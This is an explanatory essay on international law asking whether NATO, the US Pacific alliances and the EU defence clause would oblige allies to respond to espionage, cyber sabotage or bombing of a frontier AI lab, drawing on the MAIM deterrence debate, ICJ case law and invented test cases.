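# Whether mutual defense treaties cover sabotage or cyberattacks on an ally's AI labs

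## AI labs, sabotage and the right of self-defence: the background

In a mutual defense treaty, states promise to help one another if one of them suffers an armed attack. The best known are the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO, and the 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan. Their signatories were thinking mainly of invasion and bombardment. NATO and the US–Japan alliance have since said that a cyberattack can also qualify, though neither has said when. The treaties leave open whether they would ever cover an attack on a private company that trains advanced AI models, and a secret attack is the hardest case. The question has become practical since 2025, when strategists began to argue in print that states will sabotage each other's AI projects.

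### What a frontier AI lab consists of

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Its most valuable possession is its model weights, the files of numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run or copy the model. Producing them takes months of work on very expensive machines, but copying them costs almost nothing. Much of the lab's research know-how is in its code, the software that prepares the data, runs the training and delivers the finished model to customers.

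Training also needs computing power on an industrial scale. A Brookings paper on building data centres overseas describes massive clusters of specialised chips that consume vast amounts of electricity and need sophisticated cooling. Many labs rent this capacity from cloud companies, so the data centre may belong to a different firm and be in a different country from the lab. Finally, labs depend on a fairly small number of researchers and engineers who know how to rebuild everything else if something goes wrong.

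Several of the leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, and the United States is a party to both treaties. Other allied countries also have important labs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but has been American-owned since Google bought it in 2014. An attack on its London offices would endanger people on British soil, while much of the financial loss would fall on shareholders in the United States. Mistral AI, which three French researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is a French company with foreign investors. The harm from an attack on Mistral would be more concentrated in France.

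### Why a rival state might sabotage a lab

Some motives for attacking an AI lab are ordinary, such as catching up with a competitor or slowing it down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a more alarming one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that alone had such AI could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including weapons that would cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If that state kept control of its AI, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. The paper concludes that rivals would prefer to disable the project before it succeeds, because either outcome puts their survival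 at risk.

Rival states also have the means to sabotage AI projects. Large data centres are hard to protect from missiles. Burying them would be very expensive and add years to construction, and neither burial nor missile defence would stop a hacker or a disloyal employee. A state that bids for AI dominance must therefore expect sabotage, which should make it hesitate. The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. They believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

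Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage against a lab's staff, devices and offices. Next comes covert sabotage, which in their scheme includes stealing model weights and secretly interfering to degrade training or make chips fail more often. Overt sabotage follows, with cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants and the deletion of code. Above that are physical attacks on the same sites and, at the top, wider hostilities. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a lab may blame a spoiled run on bad luck, and the saboteur can expect little diplomatic trouble. This is awkward for an alliance, because a careful saboteur would choose the methods least likely to look like an attack.

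The main criticism of MAIM came from Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Their paper, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compares it with nuclear deterrence. The victim of a nuclear launch can see it coming, knows who fired and can be confident of hitting back. AI progress is gradual, so there is no obvious moment at which a rival should act, and a government might hide a project or misjudge how dangerous it is. Attacks that use AI could be very hard to trace. Sabotage might also fail, since a lab can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. They also warn that the saboteur risks retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than sabotage.

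Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this criticism holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on disabling a project beforehand. They argue that MAIM does not need attribution (establishing who carried out an act), because a government will fear losing its project whoever the saboteur might be. They propose one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. They also think some vagueness is useful, and cite the American power grid, which no rival has brought down by cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly what would provoke a response. They argue that many of the dangers critics raise come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

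The reply about attribution works for the saboteur's purposes, but it doesn't help the victim's allies, who cannot defend anyone against a state they have not identified. Whether MAIM would be stable matters less here than it does to MAIM's proponents, because a lab in an allied country is in danger as soon as one hostile government believes it would gain from sabotage, even if the critics are right that the belief is mistaken.

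Both sides have mostly the United States and China in mind, and Wildeford and Delaney explicitly assume an American lead. A lab in London or Paris would be a less obvious target, but it might still be attacked because it may hold weights or methods that belong to an American parent company. China is also not the only possible attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, warns that Russia may find new ways to threaten or exploit data centres in Europe. Sabotage may also be cheap. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one kind of attack costing as little as $20,000 could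 put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year.

By 2026 the idea had reached mainstream defence circles in Washington, this time with China as the target. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets there first. Press coverage was blunter, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). CNAS's summary and recommendations do not mention strikes. Stokes does treat them as an option, but he warns that they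 would be the most dangerous one and the most likely to lead to war, as quoted by the French site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.

The recommendation is to rehearse a decision, which falls well short of calling for strikes. CNAS also doubts the premise behind MAIM's urgency, because a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. Still, if American analysts can discuss strikes on Chinese data centres as a policy option, analysts in Beijing or Moscow can presumably do the same for data centres in allied countries.

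### Force, self-defence and spying

Mutual defense treaties rest on two articles of the UN Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves an exception for a member of the United Nations that suffers an armed attack. That state may use force to defend itself until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace, and it must immediately report its actions to the Council. Other states may use force to help it if it asks, which lawyers call collective self-defence. In a mutual defense treaty, states promise to give help that Article 51 only permits.

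One article refers to "force" and the other to "armed attack". On the majority view, an armed attack is the more serious of the two, so a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. It may protest, impose sanctions or take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state may take against the wrongdoer to make it stop, provided the act involves no force.

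In defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that a threat to sabotage it is therefore self-defence. This may be persuasive as strategy, but it is weak as law, because Article 51 of the UN Charter applies if an armed attack "occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. Governments disagree about how early a state may act against an imminent attack, and a weapon that a rival might one day invent with the help of an unfinished model is a much more distant danger.

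Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption, whether by physical means, through computer networks or with the help of an insider, whereas espionage only takes information. No general treaty bans spying in peacetime, most large states do it, and states usually respond by prosecuting the agents or expelling diplomats. A state that sabotages property in another country has a much weaker legal position. It will usually have violated that country's sovereignty, and if the consequences are serious enough, it will have used force.

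Espionage and sabotage are harder to tell apart on computers, since an intruder who can copy a file can often change or delete it too, and the lab may not know for weeks what the intruder came to do. The MAIM ladder places stolen weights beside spoiled training runs, which makes strategic sense because stealing the weights wipes out much of the lab's lead without breaking anything. Legally, though, the theft is still espionage, however great the loss, because the lab still has its model. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep it that way. A country whose experts advise it to prepare to steal a rival's AGI is unlikely to want a rule that treats such thefts as armed attacks.

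### Five test cases

The cases below and their figures are invented. The target in each is the same private lab, which has its headquarters and main data centre in an allied country. A rival state is responsible in every case, whether or not anyone can prove it.

1. Theft of weights. Over six weeks intruders copy the weights of a model that cost $1.5 billion to train. The lab keeps its own copy and its service never stops, but the rival gains about nine months of progress and the lab expects to lose $4 billion in sales. Nobody is hurt.

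2. Hidden corruption of a training run. For four months hackers and an employee in the rival's pay interfere with the training of a new model, which turns out far worse than the lab had planned. The lab needs two more months to discover why, writes off $900 million of computing time and falls eight months behind. All of its machines still work.

3. Wiping of weights and backups. In a single night attackers delete the weights of all the lab's models, together with every backup. Customers have no service for three months while the lab retrains an older model, and full recovery takes fourteen months and $3 billion. The buildings and chips are intact.

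4. A covert explosion that kills people. A bomb goes off in the data centre during a night shift, killing twelve people and injuring thirty. It destroys $1.2 billion of equipment and delays the lab by ten months. No state admits to it.

5. An open missile or drone strike. Missiles launched from the rival's territory hit the data centre in daylight, kill sixty people and do $6 billion of damage, which sets the lab back two years. The rival's government announces the strike that afternoon and says that it had to stop a dangerous AI project.

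The wiping costs the lab more money and delays its work longer than the explosion does, but it injures nobody and causes no visible damage. How an alliance ranks the two cases depends on which kinds of harm it thinks "armed attack" covers.

### The questions an alliance must answer

When the victim's government asks its allies for help, they have five questions to settle in order. A "no" to any of them means the mutual defense clause does not cover the event, although the allies may still help in other ways.

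Allies must first decide whether there was an armed attack, and the theft of model weights may not qualify. They must then decide whether an attack on a lab, which is a company and perhaps foreign-owned, counts as an attack on a state that is party to the treaty. Location also matters, because the treaties protect particular territories. If a European lab rents computing power in the Gulf, an essential part of its operations lies outside the area that NATO's members promised to defend. The danger there is real, since Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the start of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, as Fortune (2026) reported.

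The allies must also know who did it. After the missile strike they would know within hours, but after the corrupted training run they might need months to establish that there had been an attacker at all. Finally, the victim has to ask for help. Its government might prefer to keep quiet to hide the lab's poor security, protect the intelligence sources that identified the culprit, or avoid a war over a data centre. Without its request, the other members have no right of collective self-defence, even if they are sure what happened.

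## What each treaty obliges an ally to do

None of the main mutual defense treaties obliges every ally to send troops, even when the allies agree that an armed attack has taken place. Most leave the choice of response largely to each ally, and all of them protect only certain places.

### The wording of the promises

In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each member promises to assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so each member decides how much help to give. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), an official guide to the clause, confirms that the help need not be military. A member must do something it can present as helping to restore security in the North Atlantic area. But if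 an ally's AI lab lost its model weights, a government that sent investigators and emergency funds could plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

The treaty has no set procedure for calling on this help. According to NATO, the duty arises once a member has suffered an armed attack and has requested or agreed to collective action. In practice, the members would meet in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, and decide by consensus whether to invoke Article 5, meaning to declare that it applies. The Belfer Center's *NATO’s Article 5 Explained* treats unanimity as a requirement, and a joint declaration does need it. However, the duty to help falls on each member separately. One reluctant government could block the declaration and any NATO operation, but the others could still help on their own.

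Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutions. Some governments, including Germany's, need their parliament's consent before sending forces abroad, so even a willing ally may be slow to respond.

Article 4 contains a lighter duty, which is to consult whenever any member believes that a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. It requires no armed attack, so it applies much earlier and suits the theft of model weights, or a spoiled training run whose cause is still in dispute. The Belfer Center lists nine cases since 2003, all concerning either threats to Turkey or Russian aggression. Some ended with a statement of condemnation, but consultation can also lead to substantial help. In October 2012, after Syrian shells killed Turkish civilians, Turkey settled for Article 4 instead of Article 5 and still received Patriot air-defence missiles.

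The American treaties in the Pacific share a different formula. Each party accepts that an armed attack on the other would be "dangerous to its own peace and safety" and promises that it would "act to meet the common danger", following its own constitutional procedures. The formula does not mention armed force or equate an attack on one party with an attack on all.

| Treaty | Trigger | Area covered | Duty | Who decides |
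|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949), Articles 5 and 6 | Armed attack on a member | Members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, and North Atlantic islands north of the Tropic of Cancer; also forces, ships and aircraft in and around that area | Assist with "such action as it deems necessary" | Each member, normally after talks in the North Atlantic Council |
| US–Japan (1960), Article V | Armed attack on either party | Territories under Japan's administration | "Act to meet the common danger" | Each government, under its constitution |
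| US–South Korea (1953), Article III | Armed attack on either party | Territories under either party's control in "the Pacific area" | The same | The same |
| US–Philippines (1951), Articles IV and V | Armed attack on either party | Each party's home territory and Pacific islands; also forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | The same | The same |
| Australia, New Zealand and the US (ANZUS, 1951), Articles IV and V | Armed attack on any party | Each party's home territory and Pacific islands; also forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | The same | The same |
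| Treaty on European Union, Article 42(7) (in force since 2009) | Armed aggression against a member state | That state's territory | "Aid and assistance by all the means in their power" | Each member state, in talks with the victim |

Protection also depends on troop deployments and political relations, so the vaguer Pacific wording doesn't necessarily make it weaker. The United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea, and an attack on either country could easily kill some of them. In 1986 the United States suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in a dispute over visits by nuclear ships, although the treaty's text had not changed.

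The EU's clause has the strongest wording of the six. Its term "armed aggression" probably means the same as "armed attack", since the French text of Article 51 of the UN Charter uses *agression armée*. But the clause does not override some members' special defence policies, such as the neutrality of Ireland and Austria. NATO also remains the foundation of collective defence for countries that belong to both. France invoked Article 42(7) in November 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and then had to arrange help with each partner separately. Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to support the campaign against Islamic State. Because France belongs to both organisations, an attack on Mistral's Paris offices could bring in both NATO and the EU. An attack on Google DeepMind's London offices could bring in only NATO, because Britain has left the EU.

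### Why the United States wanted room to choose

In 1948, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, which was stricter than NATO's Article 5. They promised to give any member under attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". According to NATO, the European negotiators of the 1949 treaty wanted the United States to send its forces automatically if one of their countries was attacked. The Americans refused to make so specific a pledge, so Article 5 was worded more loosely.

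*NATO's Response to Aggression*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, explains that the United States chose the wording of the North Atlantic Treaty so that an aggressive European government could not drag it into a war. It also did not want to defend Europe's colonies, which then covered much of the world. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where leading members objected to any text that might commit the country to war automatically. Two years later, the American diplomat John Foster Dulles avoided the same argument over the Pacific treaties by borrowing from the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, which called European interference in the Americas "dangerous to our peace and safety".

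All 32 members of NATO now have the freedom that Washington insisted on. If saboteurs blew up a data centre in Virginia, Portugal and Slovakia could each decide how much to do about it. That might encourage an attacker, but the loose wording may also make it easier for allies to invoke Article 5. If the clause meant automatic war, few governments would want to apply it to the wiping of a company's files. Because they can respond with sanctions, intelligence or technical help, they could declare that it applies without committing themselves to war. I think this second effect matters more in covert cases, where many governments would want a response short of force.

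### Where the promises apply

Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty defines the area the treaty covers. Hawaii lies outside it, as do the Falkland Islands, which Argentina invaded in 1982. The area originally included the part of Algeria that France governed as home territory, but this ended when Algeria became independent in 1962.

An attack on a lab in California would oblige every other NATO member to help. Australia and the Philippines would have to act too, since their treaties cover the home territory of the United States. Australia invoked ANZUS in September 2001 after attacks on New York and Washington, which are far from the Pacific. South Korea's obligation is less certain, because its treaty doesn't define "the Pacific area".

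Japan would have no obligation under Article V if a lab in the United States were attacked, because the article covers only attacks in territories under Japan's administration. This one-sided arrangement reflects Japan's 1947 constitution, which renounces war. In return for protection, Japan lets American forces use bases on its soil. Laws passed in 2015 allow Japan to use force to help an ally if an attack also threatens Japan's own survival, but they don't require it to, and a sabotaged training run in San Francisco would hardly meet that condition. An armed attack on a data centre near Tokyo would oblige both governments to act, whichever country's lab uses it.

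Suppose the lab in the open missile strike has its offices in Paris but rents its main data centre in Qatar, and the missiles destroy the data centre and nearly ruin the company. The lab is invented, but Qatar does have ambitions in AI and signed an AI pact with the United States in November 2026 (Arab News, *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*, 2026).

No NATO member owes France help under Article 5, because the missiles landed outside Europe and North America. The Tropic of Cancer only marks the southern edge of the North Atlantic area, so Doha's position slightly north of it doesn't bring it under the treaty. The EU clause doesn't apply either, since the strike was not on French territory. French deaths at the site would increase the political pressure but wouldn't bring the building into the treaty area. France could still call for consultations under Article 4, which has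 no geographical limit, and its allies could choose to help. To use force in collective self-defence, they would most likely need a request from Qatar, the country the missiles hit.

A similar gap exists inside Europe. Ireland belongs to the EU but not to NATO, and cloud companies run many large data centres around Dublin. An armed attack on one of these data centres would oblige France and Germany to help Ireland under Article 42(7). The United States would have no treaty duty to help, even if the data centre was training an American lab's best model.

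A cyberattack's location is harder to determine. If hackers wipe the Paris lab's weights from its servers in Qatar, the files disappear there, but the company loses service and income in France. France could argue that it had suffered the attack in Europe, and a cautious ally could reply that the damage was in the Gulf. The treaty's negotiators had no reason to provide for such a case in 1949. France would have a better argument if the hackers had also deleted backups on French soil.

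### The invocation of 2001

NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001. On the evening of 12 September, the North Atlantic Council agreed that Article 5 would cover the attacks if an investigation showed they had been directed from abroad. Lord Robertson, NATO's secretary general, informed the UN. On 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation's findings, the Council confirmed that Article 5 applied.

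Two days later, NATO records, the allies agreed on eight measures. They undertook to:

- share more intelligence about terrorism;
- help countries that faced a greater terrorist threat because they supported the campaign;
- improve security at American and other allied facilities on their territory;
- replace some of the forces that the campaign would draw away from NATO's own area;
- give blanket permission for military flights through their airspace;
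- open their ports and airfields, including for refuelling;
- be ready to send part of NATO's naval forces to the eastern Mediterranean;
- be ready to send some of NATO's airborne early-warning aircraft.

The last two measures led to operations. From 9 October 2001 until mid-May 2002, seven radar aircraft helped patrol American skies, and 830 crew members from 13 countries flew more than 360 sorties. On 26 October NATO ships began patrolling the Mediterranean for terrorist activity, a mission that lasted in various forms until 2016. None of the eight measures committed a member to combat. The United States began its war in Afghanistan on 7 October with allies that had chosen to join, and the Council had expressly left it free to act alone.

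A package of this kind might be more useful than a bombing campaign to a country whose lab was attacked. Allied intelligence agencies could help trace the culprits, and allies could guard other data centres. They could also lend the lab computing power, much as they replaced American forces in 2001. But allies provided the 2001 package after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, and there is no reason to expect more after an attack that wipes a hard drive.

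The allies could also follow the conditional decision of 12 September. After the covert explosion, they could agree within a day that Article 5 would apply if the evidence pointed abroad, then take weeks to examine the evidence. The Belfer Center is more worried about the delay, which might give an aggressor time to escalate or secure a limited gain. That danger is greatest when more attacks are coming. A saboteur that wanted only to set one lab back by ten months would already have succeeded before the Council first met.

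### A promise without a treaty

Governments can also promise protection without signing a treaty. After an Israeli airstrike on Doha killed six people in September 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September promising to protect Qatar. Under the order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States "shall regard" an armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security. It "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, including military ones if necessary.

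On paper, the order's commitment is at least as firm as Article 5. It has no equivalent of "as it deems necessary" and no reference to constitutional processes like those in the Pacific treaties. It is also much stronger than what some other partners have received. In a 2023 agreement quoted by AGSI, a Washington research institute that studies the Gulf, the United States and Bahrain promised only to meet at once "at the most senior levels" and work out a response.

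Trump's order pledging to defend Qatar is weaker in form than a treaty. He made the promise alone, whereas President Eisenhower sent the Japan treaty to the Senate for its consent in March 1960, as the U.S. Senate's *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) records. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security* points out that Qatar promised nothing in return, at least in public, and that Congress had no formal role. It is also unclear whether the order binds the United States in international law. The International Court of Justice held in 1974, in a case about France's promise to stop nuclear tests in the Pacific, that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to. The repeated "shall" in the order suggests such an intention, but a later president could revoke the order with a signature. A NATO member can also leave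 its treaty, but only after a year's notice, which gives its allies time to prepare.

The order's mention of critical infrastructure adds less protection for data centres than it seems to, because the order doesn't define the term and a data centre in Qatar is on Qatari territory anyway. The mention might help in a dispute over a cyberattack that disabled a data centre without physically damaging it, but Qatar would still have to show that the cyberattack was an armed attack, as it would under a treaty.

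The order was first seriously tested during the 2026 war with Iran. On 18 March, hours after Israel attacked Iran's largest gas field, Iran struck Qatar's gas plant at Ras Laffan. Doha News' *Qatar turns to diplomacy as Gulf states demand new security terms* puts the damage at about 17 per cent of the country's liquefied gas export capacity and $20 billion a year in losses. The next day Trump threatened to blow up the entire Iranian field if Iran attacked Qatar again, according to Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Mideast Energy Infrastructure* (2026). American forces were also helping the Gulf states shoot down most of the incoming missiles and drones, the Stimson Center notes. But the United States was already at war with Iran, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do for Qatar in peacetime.

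The order still appears to be in force. The Federal Register showed no amendment or revocation in July 2026, and on 23 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio renewed the American commitment to Qatar's security, according to a joint statement in Al Arab's *بيان مشترك حول الحوار الاستراتيجي الثامن بين دولة قطر والولايات المتحدة الأمريكية* (2026). Qatar had also signed a mutual defense agreement with Turkey ten days earlier, according to Reuters' *Turkiye, Qatar sign mutual defense agreement, pledge unified stance against attack* (2026). Turkey's promise to Qatar does not bind the other NATO members.

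## What counts as an armed attack

Neither the treaties nor the UN Charter defines an armed attack. Lawyers usually start from two judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. In both, the Court rejected a US claim of self-defence. The Court's rulings bind only the parties to a case. Many governments have still adopted its general approach to armed attacks, but the United States has not.

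### Nicaragua v. United States (1986)

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also carried out secret attacks of its own. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice found that agents paid by the CIA had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports and blown up an underwater oil pipeline. The agents had also raided the port of Corinto, destroying five storage tanks and millions of gallons of fuel. A former contra leader said the CIA had told the rebels to claim such attacks as their own, though the judges thought this was probably hearsay.

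The United States argued that it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours. It said Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador and raiding Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court therefore had to decide which hostile acts give other states a right to use force.

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. This distinction is now the majority view. The Court set out its test when discussing armed bands that one state sends into another. Such an operation is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A smaller operation may be "a mere frontier incident". The Court also held that supplying weapons to foreign rebels can be an illegal use of force but is not an armed attack, so arms shipments to rebels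 in El Salvador could not justify the United States' use of force against Nicaragua.

The Court gave no figures for scale or effects. It also did not decide whether the raids on Honduras and Costa Rica were serious enough to count as armed attacks, because it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motives. That suggests the reasons for an attack can matter as well as the damage.

The judges ruled that the CIA's mining and its attacks on the oil sites were uses of force, and did not need to decide whether they were also armed attacks. The ruling is a useful precedent for sabotage of an AI lab because, under it, a state that secretly blows up industrial property in another country has at least used force, even if it hires foreigners to do it and denies involvement.

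For collective self-defence, the International Court of Justice required the victim to declare that it had suffered an armed attack and to ask for help. El Salvador did both publicly only in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began. Honduras and Costa Rica never mentioned collective self-defence. The judges took this as evidence that the three governments had not believed they were under armed attack.

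Some lawyers doubt that a formal declaration is necessary. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out rules drawn up by lawyers from North America, Europe and Israel. The lawyers found no case of collective self-defence without a request for help, but they did find requests without a declaration. In September 2014 Iraq asked for military aid against Islamic State without using the words "armed attack", and several governments then said they were acting in collective self-defence. A country whose lab had been bombed could therefore ask its allies for help privately. But if its government had spent months telling the public that the explosion was a gas leak, it would struggle to persuade anyone later that it had believed it was under armed attack.

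The threshold matters even more to allies than to the victim. The Court held that when force falls short of an armed attack, the victim may take proportionate countermeasures, but other states may not take countermeasures or use force on its behalf. They can still help in lawful ways, such as sending investigators.

### Oil Platforms (2003)

The second case arose from the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, when American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy attacked an Iranian offshore oil complex. On 14 April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine, which injured ten sailors and badly damaged the ship without sinking it. Four days later American forces attacked two more oil complexes in a larger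 operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. According to *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018), the National Iranian Oil Company owned all three complexes and ran them as a business.

The International Court of Justice (2003) held that none of these American attacks was lawful self-defence. The United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile or laid the mine. Even if Iran had been behind the missile and several earlier incidents, the judges did not think these together amounted to an armed attack on the United States. One reason was that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular tanker. A bomb inside a data centre would leave much less doubt about the intended target.

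The judges wrote that they did "not exclude the possibility" that mining a single warship, in this case the Roberts, might be enough to justify self-defence. This remark was not a ruling, since there were already problems with proving the claim, but it shows that the threshold may be fairly low. The mine killed nobody, whereas the covert explosion kills twelve people. However, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces and a data centre usually belongs to a company, which is a separate problem.

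The two judgments are hard to reconcile. In *International Law in Cyberspace*, Schmitt (2012) complains of "inexplicable distinctions" between a frontier incident, which does not count as an armed attack, and damage to one warship, which might. He directed the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, and says its experts struggled with the same problem.

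One way to distinguish an armed attack from a frontier incident is to ask who decided to attack. Soldiers who meet on a disputed border may start shooting without orders from their capital. A claims commission for Ethiopia and Eritrea, which Graham quotes, held that local clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die. But mining a shipping lane or planting a bomb in a data centre hundreds of miles from any border takes planning. On this reading, a lab bombing is unlikely to count as a frontier incident, even if it kills only a few people.

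### The American view

For decades the United States has rejected the Court's distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force. In 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, restated the US view that the right of self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* notes that the Pentagon's manual repeats this position. According to Schmitt, none of the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed with it. France, Finland and the Netherlands also distinguish armed attacks from lesser uses of force.

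Supporters of the Court's threshold can point out that the Charter uses two different terms, "use of force" and "armed attack." They also want to stop small incidents from growing into wars. That danger is greater in an alliance, because an armed attack on one member allows all the others to use force too.

Critics reply that a high threshold rewards states that make frequent small attacks. An essay in American Affairs argues that international judges have put democracies in an untenable position by barring them from answering low-level threats with force. Defenders of the threshold can answer that the victim can still take countermeasures, and that linked small attacks may together amount to an armed attack. The American side also has a good answer to the fear of escalation, since force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate whatever the threshold, so a small attack would justify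 only a small response.

Suppose a foreign agent sets fire to a transformer outside the lab's data centre. Nobody is hurt, replacing the transformer costs $4 million, and the lab loses two days of work. Under the Court's test, the victim probably has no right to use force. On the American view it might, but only if force were still necessary. Once the fire is out and the agent has left the country, a military strike would look like retaliation, which both sides regard as illegal. The American position therefore matters most while sabotage is still under way or when more is clearly coming.

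This reading would also be awkward for the United States, because if every illegal use of force were an armed attack, burning a transformer near Rotterdam or Osaka would trigger America's own treaty duties. The word "potentially" and the loose wording of the treaties leave room to avoid this. America's allies would not have to accept its reading anyway.

### Why secrecy does not settle the matter

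A secret attack can be an armed attack. The Court's test is about what an operation did, so it doesn't matter whether the attackers wore uniforms or their government admits to sending them. There is no legal reason to treat an agent's bomb more leniently than a missile that would have killed as many people. Graham also treats unacknowledged operations, sometimes called "secret warfare" or "shadow wars", as possible armed attacks. The type of weapon doesn't matter either. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which Schmitt quotes, the Court said that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed".

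Secrecy helps the saboteur in two other ways, mainly by making responsibility harder to prove but also by delaying any response. A state must act in self-defence within a reasonable period, and the longer it waits after an attack has ended, the more its response looks like revenge. Graham says there is no fixed deadline and that a state may need time to prepare. But if the allies took nine months to identify the bombers, they would have to show that force was still needed, most likely because the same state was planning more attacks. The United States made a similar claim in October 2001, when it told the Security Council that its campaign in Afghanistan was meant to prevent and deter further attacks.

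This limit applies only to force. Even if it were too late for a military response, the allies could still invoke the treaty.

### Applying the test to the explosion and the missile strike

The rule in Graham is easier to apply than the Court's. Under that rule, deliberate force is an armed attack if it causes, or is liable to cause, human casualties or significant physical damage. "Significant" excludes only token or trifling damage. The manual acknowledges that states disagree about the threshold and that much depends on context, so its rule probably sets the threshold lower than some European governments would. Assuming that a rival state was clearly responsible, lawyers would probably judge variations on the two cases as follows.

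| What happens | The Court's test | Rule in Graham | American view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs smash cameras and cut a cable; repairs cost $20,000 | No | No | Doubtful, since this may not be a use of force |
| A fire destroys a $4 million transformer; nobody is hurt | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| A bomb destroys $1.2 billion of equipment in an empty building | Probably | Yes | Yes |
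| A bomb kills one guard and does little damage | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Guards find the bomb and defuse it | Disputed | Probably | Probably |
| The covert explosion: twelve dead, thirty injured, $1.2 billion of damage | Very probably | Yes | Yes |
| The open missile strike: sixty dead, $6 billion of damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The death of one guard would divide lawyers most sharply. Some would point out that border clashes have killed more people without anyone treating them as armed attacks. Others would reply that this was a bombing deep inside an ally's territory, planned by a foreign government. The United States said it had suffered an armed attack when militants killed its ambassador and three other Americans in Libya in 2012. But Graham notes that the United States has tended to take this view when the victims were officials or had other ties to the government, which a private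 security guard would not have.

The empty building raises the question of whether damage alone is enough. In its official position on cyberattacks, Finland mentions "substantial material damage" as well as death and injury, but says that nobody can set an exact figure. Over a billion dollars of destroyed equipment would be hard to call insubstantial. A warning beforehand might save lives, but the bombing would still be a use of force. In April 1988 American crews warned the staff of the Iranian platforms to leave before opening fire, and the International Court of Justice still treated the attacks as armed force. According to Iran, production on both complexes stopped for about four years.

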